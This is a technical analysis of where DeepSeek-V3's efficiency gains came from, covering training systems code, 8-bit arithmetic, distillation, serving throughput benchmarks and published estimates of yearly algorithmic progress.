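Without the overlap, the chips could also have used all 132 processors for arithmetic. That would have cut the computing time from 54 days to about 46 at best. The possible runs compare as follows:

| Run without overlap | Time for traffic | Total time | Compared with the real run |
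|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic by a count of bytes, with DeepSeek's savings | 17 to 21 days | 63 to 67 days | 1.2× |
| Traffic takes as long as computation | 46 days | 92 days | 1.7× |
| Epoch AI's pessimistic traffic, without DeepSeek's savings | 45 days or more | 91 days or more | 1.7× or more |

The overlap probably made V3's training between 1.2 and 1.7 times as fast. The 1.2 figure is too low if the network often ran below full speed, as networks usually do when thousands of chips send data at once.

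### What 8-bit arithmetic added

On an H800, 8-bit arithmetic is at most twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. The overall gain must have been smaller, because DeepSeek kept attention, the routing step and several other operations at higher precision. If the operations it moved to 8 bits had taken half the computing time in a 16-bit run, doubling their speed would have made computation 1.33 times as fast. If they had taken two thirds, computation would have been 1.5 times as fast.

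The 8-bit arithmetic also explains how a sparse model could match Llama's speed per chip. Meta trained Llama in 16-bit arithmetic and averaged 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip. If 8-bit arithmetic made V3's run 1.33 to 1.5 times as fast, the same run in 16 bits would have averaged only 2.3 to 2.6 × 10^14. The faster arithmetic roughly made up for the inefficiency of a mixture of experts. Meta could also have used 8-bit arithmetic, which would have reduced Llama's GPU hours without changing its FLOP.

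Training in 8 bits is risky because an 8-bit number can represent only a narrow range of values. If one value is unusually large, the software has to scale the others down with it, and small values can then round to zero. DeepSeek reduces this loss by scaling numbers in small groups, of 128 for the values passing through the model and 128 × 128 for its parameters. DeepSeek also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up products of 8-bit numbers, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. The software therefore moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products.

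With these precautions, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's in tests on models with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The report also says that when DeepSeek used the 128 × 128 groups for the gradients (which determine how each parameter changes), a 16-billion-parameter model broke down during training on about 300 billion tokens. A lab that reads this doesn't need to use chip time on the same failed experiment.

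### The combined value of the systems code

The gains from overlap and 8-bit arithmetic affect each other, so multiplying them would be misleading. Faster computation leaves less time for traffic to run alongside it, but 8-bit numbers also reduce the traffic. It is safer to estimate how long the whole run would have taken without either. Computation in 16 bits would have taken about 61 to 69 days. Traffic would have added 22 days if DeepSeek had still sent each token to at most four servers, and 45 or more if it hadn't. The total is between 83 and 114 days, or 1.5 to 2.1 times the real run.

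Pre-training would then have used between 4.1 and 5.6 million GPU hours instead of 2.7 million. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, the extra hours would have cost about $3 million to $6 million. Even this slower version of V3 would have used less than a fifth of Llama's GPU hours, so V3's design accounts for most of the difference in GPU hours between the two models.

But engineers choose a design partly for how well it runs on their chips. Without a way to hide the traffic, DeepSeek might have used fewer and larger experts, kept each token on fewer servers or trained a smaller model. Any of these might have lowered quality somewhat but saved some of the lost time. The estimate of 1.5 to 2.1 is therefore the code's value to a lab that would train V3 exactly as it is, and a lab free to adjust the model would lose less without the code.

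It also assumes that the lab has no other software for the job. When DeepSeek released DeepEP, its code for moving tokens between experts, labs could already use Nvidia's standard communication library and several older systems for training mixtures of experts. Later evidence suggests that DeepEP was better than these options on chips of the H800's generation. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training framework, lists the best settings found for training V3. The settings for H100s include DeepEP, with computation and communication overlapped, while those for the newer GB200 and GB300 chips replace it with HybridEP.

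DeepEP can be a poor choice on newer chips. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) describes software for Nvidia racks in which 72 chips share fast links. Its developers replaced the DeepEP-based part of their training system and got 41% more tokens per second on 512 GB300s. In two of their tests, both using DeepSeek-V4-Pro's dimensions, the fastest existing software was Nvidia's standard library in one and HybridEP in the other. DeepEP is most useful on the older chips and slower networks that DeepSeek wrote it for, which many restricted labs use.

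### What the published code cannot supply

A lab could install all of this code and still fail to train a model as good as V3, because it would lack V3's training data. DeepSeek does not provide the text or the proportions of each kind. It says only that it raised the share of mathematics and programming over V2's, added languages beyond English and Chinese, and removed more duplicates.

Meta's experience suggests that data can matter more than design. Llama 3 has nearly the same design as Llama 2, and Meta attributes Llama 3's improvement mainly to better and more varied data and to larger training runs. Researchers who compare models by FLOP and benchmark scores would credit the gains from better data to "algorithms".

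V3 leads Llama by more than ten points in mathematics and programming but is slightly behind in predicting ordinary English text. A better design should improve both results, while a training set with more mathematics and code would help mainly with those subjects. Data therefore probably explains much of V3's lead, although multi-token prediction may explain part of the lead in programming. The near-tie in text prediction is better evidence about the design, but data quality affects that too.

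Tuning is easier to copy because DeepSeek published the settings for V3, including the learning rate at each stage and the increase in batch size from 3,072 to 15,360 texts. A lab could start from these settings for a model of the same size but would have to adjust them for a different size, and the report doesn't include the experiments that led DeepSeek to its choices. Meta ran experiments of this kind, using up to 10^22 FLOP each, before it chose a model size of 405 billion parameters.

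### Distillation from R1

DeepSeek also used another of its models, an internal version of R1, to train V3. R1 produced the reasoning examples among the roughly 1.5 million used in post-training. Its answers were accurate but often too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek trained specialist models on a mixture of R1's answers and ordinary ones, then kept only the best of their outputs.

DeepSeek tested distillation on V2.5, an earlier model. It raised the model's score on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems from 74.6 to 83.2, and on a programming test from 31.1 to 37.4. The mathematics answers also nearly doubled in length, from 769 to 1,510 tokens, so the better scores require more compute each time someone uses the model.

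The finished version of V3 scored 90.2 on the mathematics problems, 16 points more than the finished Llama's 73.8. Distillation raised V2.5's score on the same test by nearly nine points, so it could account for a large part of V3's lead. DeepSeek tested the base models before distillation, so their scores are a better measure of what V3's pre-training achieved.

### The allegations about American models

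If V3's pre-training text included many outputs of stronger American models, even the base-model comparison would overstate the efficiency of DeepSeek's software. In correspondence with the reviewers of its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's base model had learned from web text, which contains AI-generated material.

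Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI called the accusation recent in April 2026, sixteen months after V3's release, so it is weak evidence about V3 itself. Some analysts look for signs that one model was trained on another's outputs by comparing the words and phrases each uses unusually often. Epoch AI reports that these comparisons could suggest DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google Gemini's, but it isn't sure how much weight to give them. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

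Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation can make training several times as efficient, though it calls the evidence patchy:

- When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, they reached scores that would otherwise have taken several times as much pre-training compute on a science test, and hundreds of times or more on a mathematics test. Epoch AI finds such a large difference between two tests suspicious.
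- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound.
- OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models they learned from. People who compared their answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but the small models do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

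Distillation can require very little text. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, or 0.03% of what V3 processed in pre-training. A small amount of another model's output, whether DeepSeek collected it on purpose or by accident, could therefore noticeably affect V3's benchmark scores, but it probably wouldn't explain V3's low loss on ordinary text, which depends on the whole training set. Epoch AI also notes that distillation works less well on smaller models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%.

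### Sources of the gain

The sizes below are rough and use different baselines, so they don't multiply to a total.

| Source | Rough size | Confidence | What DeepSeek published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 2× to 7× fewer FLOP than a dense model | High that it is large, low on the number | Paper and weights |
| Load balancing | Less than 10% of training compute | Medium | Paper |
| Multi-token prediction | Almost none by loss, up to nine points on a programming test | Medium | Paper |
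| Overlap of traffic and computation | 1.2× to 1.7× fewer GPU hours than without overlap, less against other good software | Medium | Code and paper |
| 8-bit arithmetic | At most 2×, probably 1.3× to 1.5× on computation | Medium | Paper, and code for the main routines |
| Training data | Unknown, probably large in mathematics and programming | Low | Neither |
| Tuning | Unknown | Low | Final settings in the paper, but not the experiments behind them |
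| Distillation from R1 | Six to nine points on two tests of V2.5, none for V3's base model | Medium | Method in the paper, but not the examples |
| Outputs of American models, if DeepSeek used them | Unknown for V3 | Very low | Neither |

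## Measuring gains in serving models

After training a model, a lab needs chips to run it for users, and much of the code DeepSeek released in February 2025 speeds up that work. The gain is a ratio of output per chip:

serving gain = tokens per chip-second with the new software ÷ tokens per chip-second with the old software

For a fair comparison, both versions have to run on the same chips, handle the same kind of requests, and give equally good answers equally fast.

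A loss of quality is easy to miss when a test counts only tokens per second. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, Nvidia's serving package TensorRT-LLM contained a routine written for vectors of 4,096 numbers, while V4-Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch. For more than a week, the package ran without crashing but produced invalid text, according to Shan, Quilici and Chen's *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026).

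Response speed depends on the wait for the first token and the rate at which the rest arrive. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explain that a chip serving more users at once usually produces more tokens in total, but each user gets them more slowly.

Suppose a chip generates one token for every user in each step. With the old software, a step takes 20 milliseconds plus half a millisecond per user. New software cuts the fixed part to 10 milliseconds and changes nothing else.

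| Tokens per second each user must get | Longest permitted step | Users served, old and new | Total tokens per second, old and new | Serving gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 milliseconds | 160 and 180 | 1,600 and 1,800 | 1.1× |
| 20 | 50 milliseconds | 60 and 80 | 1,200 and 1,600 | 1.3× |
| 40 | 25 milliseconds | 10 and 30 | 400 and 1,200 | 3× |

If the speed target were 50 tokens per second, the old software could not serve any users, and the gain would be undefined. Depending on the target, a developer could truthfully advertise the same code as a 10% improvement or a threefold one. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, avoids this problem by setting speed targets in advance and counting how many coding agents a system can serve while meeting them.

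### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Serving has two phases with different bottlenecks. In the first, called prefill, the software processes many of the prompt's tokens together. The chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory for many tokens, so the limit is usually its arithmetic speed.

In the stage called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, the chip fetches parameters and each user's KV cache from memory but does little arithmetic with each number it fetches, so memory is usually the limit. Serving more users at once helps because one fetch of the parameters then produces a token for each of them, but their caches must also fit in memory.

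A mixture of experts needs especially many users. V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts per layer, so with 32 users each expert gets only one token per step on average. Giving each expert 100 tokens takes 3,200 users. Engineers reach that number by spreading the experts over dozens of chips, which leaves more memory on each chip for caches and lets every expert work on tokens from all the users. Spreading the experts also creates traffic between chips, which DeepEP handles, and uneven loads, which EPLB corrects.

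Large services also read prompts and write answers on separate machines, so that new prompts don't interrupt answers in progress. A gain in reading therefore doesn't imply an equal gain in writing.

### DeepSeek's own service in early 2025

At the end of its release week, DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of serving V3 and R1, starting at noon on February 27, 2025. It used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each. They processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, and users received 20 to 22 tokens per second. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's per-server rates of about 73,700 input tokens and 14,800 output tokens per second.

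The reading rate includes tokens that the servers did not process, because 56.3% of the input was already in a cache on disk from when users had sent the same text before. Without those tokens, the rate was about 32,200.

At the stated rates, processing the day's input took about 95 servers and generating output took about 131, which adds up to the reported average. Generating output accounted for 22% of the tokens but 58% of the server time.

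At $2 per GPU hour, the day cost DeepSeek $87,072. Billing every token at R1's prices would have brought in $562,027, a profit of 545% of cost, or 85% of revenue. DeepSeek called this theoretical, and 智东西 (2025), a Chinese technology outlet, lists DeepSeek's reasons: V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. The $87,072 covers only chip rental, not staff or training.

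DeepSeek's margin and throughput figures do not show how much its software improved serving, because DeepSeek did not publish how the same chips would have performed with other software.

### The SGLang reproduction

Two months later, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported an outside test that included a baseline. The team behind SGLang, an open serving package, ran V3 on 12 servers with eight H100s each. The new version of SGLang used DeepEP, DeepGEMM and EPLB, read prompts and wrote answers on separate machines, and split each batch in two so that computation could overlap with traffic between chips. The baseline was an older SGLang arrangement in which each pair of servers ran its own copy of the model, with the matrices split across the pair's 16 chips.

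| Phase | Chips tested | Tokens per second per server | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens | 32 | 57,674 to 50,302 | Up to 3.3× |
| Writing after 2,000-token prompts | 72 | 22,282 | 5.2× |

The team attributes the gain in generating text largely to batches four times as large, which fitted in memory because each chip held fewer parameters. If the new version served four times as many users and produced 5.2 times as many tokens, each user got about 1.3 times as many tokens per second as before, rather than waiting longer. At equal speed per user, the gain would then be, if anything, more than 5.2×.

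The test does not show that SGLang beat DeepSeek's 14,800 tokens per second. With 256 users per chip, each SGLang user received about 11 tokens per second, half of what DeepSeek's users got, and waited two to five seconds for the first one. The team then halved the number of users and compared SGLang more closely with DeepSeek's published recordings of its system under test conditions. When generating text, SGLang came within 6.6% of the recorded speed. But this run partly simulated multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts an extra token and checks it in the next step. The team assumed that 70% of drafts would be right. When processing prompts, SGLang was 20% slower than the recordings, or about 6% slower when the team simulated a perfectly balanced load across experts.

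Real traffic would probably reduce the gains. The team tested each phase as if the other had unlimited chips, and it gave EPLB usage statistics that matched the test data. Under those conditions, EPLB alone raised writing throughput 2.54-fold. When users change what they ask about, the busiest experts change, and the software has to rearrange them. In DeepSeek's own recordings, reading is almost twice as fast as in its live service.

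Even so, this is the best evidence that the published libraries work outside DeepSeek. A separate team got close to DeepSeek's performance within about ten weeks of the release and also published its own code. vLLM, another open package, later reached 2,200 tokens per second per H200 with a similar design. SGLang had reached 2,785 per H100, and DeepSeek's live service 1,850 per H800. The conditions differed, so the three systems can't be ranked from these figures.

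Many Chinese companies had H20s instead. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that a server of H20s at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, ran R1 at 16,500 tokens per second for reading and 5,700 for writing, with 4,096-token prompts. The reading speed is a third of the H100 result for similar prompts, although an H20 has only 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. The H100s were evidently using a smaller share of their arithmetic capacity.

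### How a weak baseline inflates the gain

The 5.2× gain implies that the old arrangement generated about 4,300 tokens per second per server. A lab whose own software already generated 10,000 would have gained only 2.2× by switching. SGLang's baseline was already fairly efficient, since it avoided storing copies of the same KV cache on several chips, but many baselines are worse. *Throughputmaxxing*, an account of tuning V4-Flash by the serving company Doubleword, reports an increase from 5,856 to 12,802 tokens per second from changing how the chips divide up attention. Comparing a rival system with the first setting instead of the second would make its gain look 2.2× larger.

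The most extreme case comes from V4-Pro's launch. On AMD's MI355X chip, the model at first gave each user one or two tokens per second, because much of it ran on slow fallback routines. AMD's engineers replaced these and raised throughput more than 100-fold in 26 days, a gain that was so large mostly because the first version was so slow. On Nvidia's B200, where the vLLM package worked well from the start, Shan and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.7× in six weeks, at a fixed 50 tokens per second for each user.

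The B200 result is one of the cleanest measurements of a serving gain, because the model, the chip and the speed per user all stayed the same. But compounding 1.7× every six weeks into a yearly rate would be wrong, because a new model design partly resets the baseline. V4 had a new kind of attention, and engineers spent those weeks writing fast routines for it, much as they had for V3.

Gains can be quite small on a system that engineers have already tuned. DeepSeek now drafts several tokens with a low-compute procedure, and the main model checks them together. According to DeepSeek's October announcement, varying the number of drafted tokens checked based on how likely they are to be right raised throughput by 6% over always checking five.

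Model design can also reduce the computation and memory needed for serving. NVIDIA says V4 uses 73% less arithmetic per token than V3.2 and a 90% smaller KV cache. The saving in arithmetic must apply to very long texts, because V4-Pro has more active parameters than V3. To get these savings, a lab has to adopt V4 or train a model with similar attention, because it can't add them to an existing model.

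### V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips

*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released versions of its main libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips on September 30, 2026. DeepSeek released the production code in December, with data from live service. With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, V4.1-Flash typically started its answer after 277 milliseconds and then wrote 138 tokens per second for each user. At an assumed load of 80% and off-peak prices, each Ascend 950DT earned 117.9 yuan an hour, compared with 318.1 yuan for a rival chip that DeepSeek did not name. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (Zhao, 2026) infers from the hardware list that the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

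Counting cached tokens raises the Ascend chip's reading speed from about 26,000 to about 930,000 tokens per second, a difference that *DeepSeek：昇腾每小时118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026) calculates as 35.7-fold. With cached tokens included, eight Ascends would appear to read 100 times as fast as DeepSeek's H800 servers did in 2025. They read about 3.3 times as fast when cached tokens are excluded and the H800 speed is taken from DeepSeek's test recordings, and the model they run uses 4.6 times fewer parameters per token when reading.

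DeepSeek also published charts of writing speed on both chips. TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* estimates by eye from these charts that the Ascend reached 93% of the B200's throughput with eight users per chip but only 36% with 256, and concludes that the gap depends on the number of users.

That comparison holds the number of users equal, but not the speed each user gets. Dividing throughput by users gives the speed, and reading between the points on the B200's curve gives its throughput at the same speed:

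| Tokens per second for each user | Ascend 950DT, total per chip | B200 at the same speed | Ascend as a share of B200 | Share at an equal number of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 295 | 4,700 | About 15,700 | 30% | 84% |
| About 210 | 6,800 | About 22,100 | 31% | 65% |
| About 130 | 8,400 | About 26,500 | 32% | 47% |

At equal response speed, most of the variation disappears, and the Ascend produces a little under a third of the B200's output throughout this range. The two chips look similar with few users only because the B200 has spare capacity. These values are approximate, but errors in reading the charts are unlikely to explain the difference between 30% and 84%. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), a financial news digest, puts the Ascend at 33% of its rival in reading and 42% in writing. The 42% would be expected if the comparison used roughly equal numbers of users.

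A third is still more than the Ascend's 8-bit arithmetic speed would suggest, since that is only 18% of the B200's. Good software may not be the whole explanation, because the Ascend has about half the B200's memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text.

These comparisons are all between two different chips, so they don't isolate what the Ascend code contributes. Measuring that would require running older software on the same Ascends. The gain could be large for a lab that has no working alternative, though such labs are becoming rarer. When V3 and R1 came out, only Nvidia's software could serve them properly on the first day, but Huawei had optimised code ready for V4's launch. TMTPost reports that the public version of the code lacks a hand-tuned routine, so outside users get speeds up to 5% slower overall than DeepSeek does.

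### Why price is a poor proxy

A falling price per token doesn't reliably show that software has improved, though people often use it as evidence because prices are easier to find than throughput. In early 2025, DeepSeek's chip cost for generating a million tokens was about $0.30, based on its own figures for throughput and chip rent, while it charged about $2.19 for R1. It could have halved that price without improving its software, or kept the price the same after doubling its efficiency. The SGLang team put its own cost at $0.20, a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model.

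Prices also depend on margins and subsidies, which differ between companies. When V4-Pro came out, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25, according to Fortune (2026). These gaps don't measure differences in software efficiency alone, because the models also differ, and OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices to manage demand. DeepSeek expected to cut V4-Pro's price once Huawei made more Ascend 950s, and that cut would come from greater chip supply rather than better software.

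The average price also depends on how much of what users send is already cached. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek charges 1 yuan per million new input tokens off-peak and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones. At the 56.3% cache share of early 2025, a million input tokens would cost 0.45 yuan on average. At the 97.2% share of December 2026, they cost less than 0.05 yuan, a drop of about 90% with no change in listed prices.

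The number of tokens a task uses can also change, so the price per token can miss real savings for customers. Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026) reports that an October update to V4.1-Flash cut the cost of a typical agent task from 3.3 to 1.3 yuan without lowering list prices. The new version wrote shorter answers, made fewer failed attempts and used the cache more.

Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Smaller models, cheaper chips, better software and thinner margins can all contribute to this fall, so even the low end is not an estimate of the gain from serving software alone.

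### From serving back to training

Faster serving also speeds up some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers. Generating a trillion tokens would take about 100,000 H100 hours at the speed of the SGLang team's new version and 520,000 at its baseline speed. The difference is 15% of the GPU hours reported for V3's entire training.

The effect on the whole run depends on how much of its chip time goes into writing:

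overall gain = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ g)

Here, s is the share of chip time spent writing with the old software, and g is the serving gain. If writing takes half the time, a serving gain of 1.7× makes the run 1.26 times as fast, and 5.2× makes it 1.68 times as fast. If writing takes a tenth of the time, even a gain of 5.2× makes the run only 1.09 times as fast.

The right value of g may be lower than for a public service. No user is waiting, so a lab can run very large batches, and in the worked example above the gain shrank to 1.1× when users accepted slow answers. The speed of each answer still matters somewhat, because one very long answer can delay the next training step. DeepSeek also wants its calculations to be exactly repeatable during reinforcement learning to keep training stable. Shan and colleagues explain that this requirement rules out some popular speedups, although DeepSeek recovers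 part of the lost speed with custom routines.

The same arithmetic applies when a lab generates synthetic data, such as worked solutions for a later model to learn from. This work can run overnight, so total throughput matters much more than response speed. Chinese labs already use domestic chips mainly for post-training, according to Huxiu. Better serving code for Ascends could help those chips produce more practice answers.

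### Newer chips and the growth in capacity

Software is only one reason why the world can run more AI agents than a year ago. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Data Insights* that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, had grown 2.6-fold. It based this on chip sales data and its own index of inference performance. Capacity per unit of arithmetic therefore rose about 1.8-fold, but this rise can't be attributed to software alone because it may also reflect improvements in newer chips beyond faster 8-bit arithmetic.

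SGLang's results on Nvidia's GB200 show why newer chips can do more than their arithmetic speed suggests. In June 2025, the first part of LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported that each chip generated 7,583 tokens per second, 2.7 times the H100 result. By September, LMSYS had raised this to 9,087 without switching to lower-precision numbers, a software gain of 1.2× on the same chip. Using 4-bit numbers for the experts and 8-bit numbers for attention raised it to 13,386, or 4.8 times the H100 result. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so a lab that can only get older chips could install the same software and still miss much of the gain from 9,087 to 13,386.

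## How fast efficiency grows each year and whether DeepSeek-V3 was on trend

AI software improves every year, so a model that needs much less training compute than an older one may only be on trend. Judging whether DeepSeek-V3 was on trend requires a rate of software progress, which is how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year because of better algorithms and data. At 3× a year, a capability that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today will take 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year from now. Published central estimates range from 3× to 60× a year, so the same model can be far ahead of trend under one estimate and behind it under another.

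### Following the least compute that reaches a fixed score

The more direct method is to pick a level of capability and track the least training compute any lab has needed to reach it. If the first model to reach a certain test score took 10^25 FLOP to train, and the lowest figure a year later was 2 × 10^24, software progress at that level was 5× in that year. With several models that each lowered the compute needed, a researcher can plot the logarithm of compute against release date and fit a line, whose slope gives the rate of progress.

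Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with a separate line for each score level. The median slope is 16× a year. The mean, weighted by Scher's judgement of how much each level should count, is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60×.

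The gap between 16× and 60× comes entirely from how Scher combined the slopes. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he prefers the median because outliers such as xAI's Grok 3 affect it less. If the first model to reach a level used much more compute than it needed, the line starts too high and then falls steeply as more efficient developers catch up. Scher also had to leave out many closed models because their compute isn't publicly known, and he expects this omission to make his figure too low. Overall, he expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

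Some results are absurd because each line has so few points. Anson Ho, who worked on two of the other studies discussed here, collects examples in a February 2026 post for Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

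### Fitting a model of compute, capability and date

The alternative is to write down an equation that relates compute, capability and date, and fit it to all the models in a dataset instead of only the record-holders. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured capability by loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that researchers have used for decades. Their equation treats each year of progress as if it had made the model larger and its training text longer:

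loss = A ÷ (N × e^(a × years))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(b × years))^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fit supplies the other constants. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b. It doubled every 8.4 months in the version that Ho and colleagues preferred out of about 90 they tried. That is 2.7× a year, which most later writers round to 3×.

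The original 95% interval was about 5 to 14 months per doubling of efficiency, or 1.8× to 5.3× a year. With updated data, the interval in Ho's Epoch AI post is 1.5× to 64× a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with its combined capability score and uses a simpler equation:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The slope k measures how much the score rises with extra compute, and b rises as software improves. The study estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

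This result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the first Llama generation alone gives 5× a year, while Llama 2 gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. If compute raises scores only slightly, as the Llama 3.1 models suggest, software accounts for more of the observed improvement in the equation. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The same study got 9× when it followed the models with the best software at each date rather than the most capable models. A direct comparison of models with similar scores gave about 10×. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), whose result Ho also lists, used a different statistical model and got 3×.

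| Estimate | Method | Rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), 2012–2023 | Statistical model, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Statistical model, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× across the Llama generations |
| The same | Statistical model, most efficient models | 9× | 3× to 40× |
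| The same | Direct comparison | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI (2025) | Least compute, median of slopes | 16× | 2× to 200× (80%), around an expectation of 20× |
| The same | Least compute, weighted mean of slopes | 60× | As above |
| Ho's judgement (February 2026) | Reading of all the evidence, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Ho says his best guess could change from day to day. As a rough check, he compares GPT-3 from 2020 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but the newer one does far better on a general-knowledge test. The difference implies that efficiency grew 2× to 5× a year, which is below his central figure.

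### What makes the estimates unreliable

Ho is somewhat reassured that different methods all give efficiency growth of several times a year. However, the methods share much of their data. Both MIRI and *A Rosetta Stone* rely on Epoch AI's records, so an error in those records would affect both. The estimates also cover different periods, and a rate for 2012 to 2023 could be right even if progress has since sped up.

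The 2024 equation assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given date. This is clearly false, and it can bias the result either way. If the labs with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the fit attributes software improvements to compute. According to Ho's Epoch AI post, Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the 2024 estimate, an objection Ho calls potentially devastating. Dividing the exponent by nine would turn 3× a year into about 1.13×.

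Better training data also counts as software progress in all these studies, although they often describe the result as "algorithmic". At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs don't differ enough to explain that. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has mattered far more than changes such as finer-grained experts and improved load balancing, and that analyses of FLOP don't capture this. Distillation can have a particularly large effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But Ho isn't sure that data explains everything, because *A Rosetta Stone* excluded distilled models and still found fast progress.

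Efficiency estimates barely cover post-training, since few developers publish how much compute they use for it. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training progress at 3× a year, but gave no reasoning. Its own data shows that models can improve with almost no change in pre-training loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, three successive models, had nearly identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

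The rate may also change over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models tested on text from the company's own codebase. The models' loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain some of that acceleration, so it can't be read as a sevenfold rise in software progress. According to Radar Digital, measures of overall capability did not accelerate as much. Projecting a rate from the years up to 2025 into 2027 assumes that this episode makes no difference.

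### When the compute figures are wrong

Every estimate in the table depends on how much compute each model took to train, which the leading American labs mostly keep secret. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the training compute for Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. His colleague Sam McCandlish, quoted in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms.

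At least one outside estimator, Vladimir Nesov, has lowered his numbers in response. He had guessed that pre-training the first Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now suggests, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, half as much chip time and slower 16-bit arithmetic, which together imply about a quarter of the FLOP. He also notes that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

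If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, the yearly rate of efficiency growth stays the same, because it depends only on ratios. The rate changes if the error grows or shrinks over time. Suppose outsiders estimated compute correctly for 2024 models but estimated three times the true amount for 2026 models. If they measured efficiency growth of 3× a year over those two years, the true rate would be 5.2×. Kaplan's correction could therefore mean that software has improved faster than people thought, but only if earlier estimates were more accurate.

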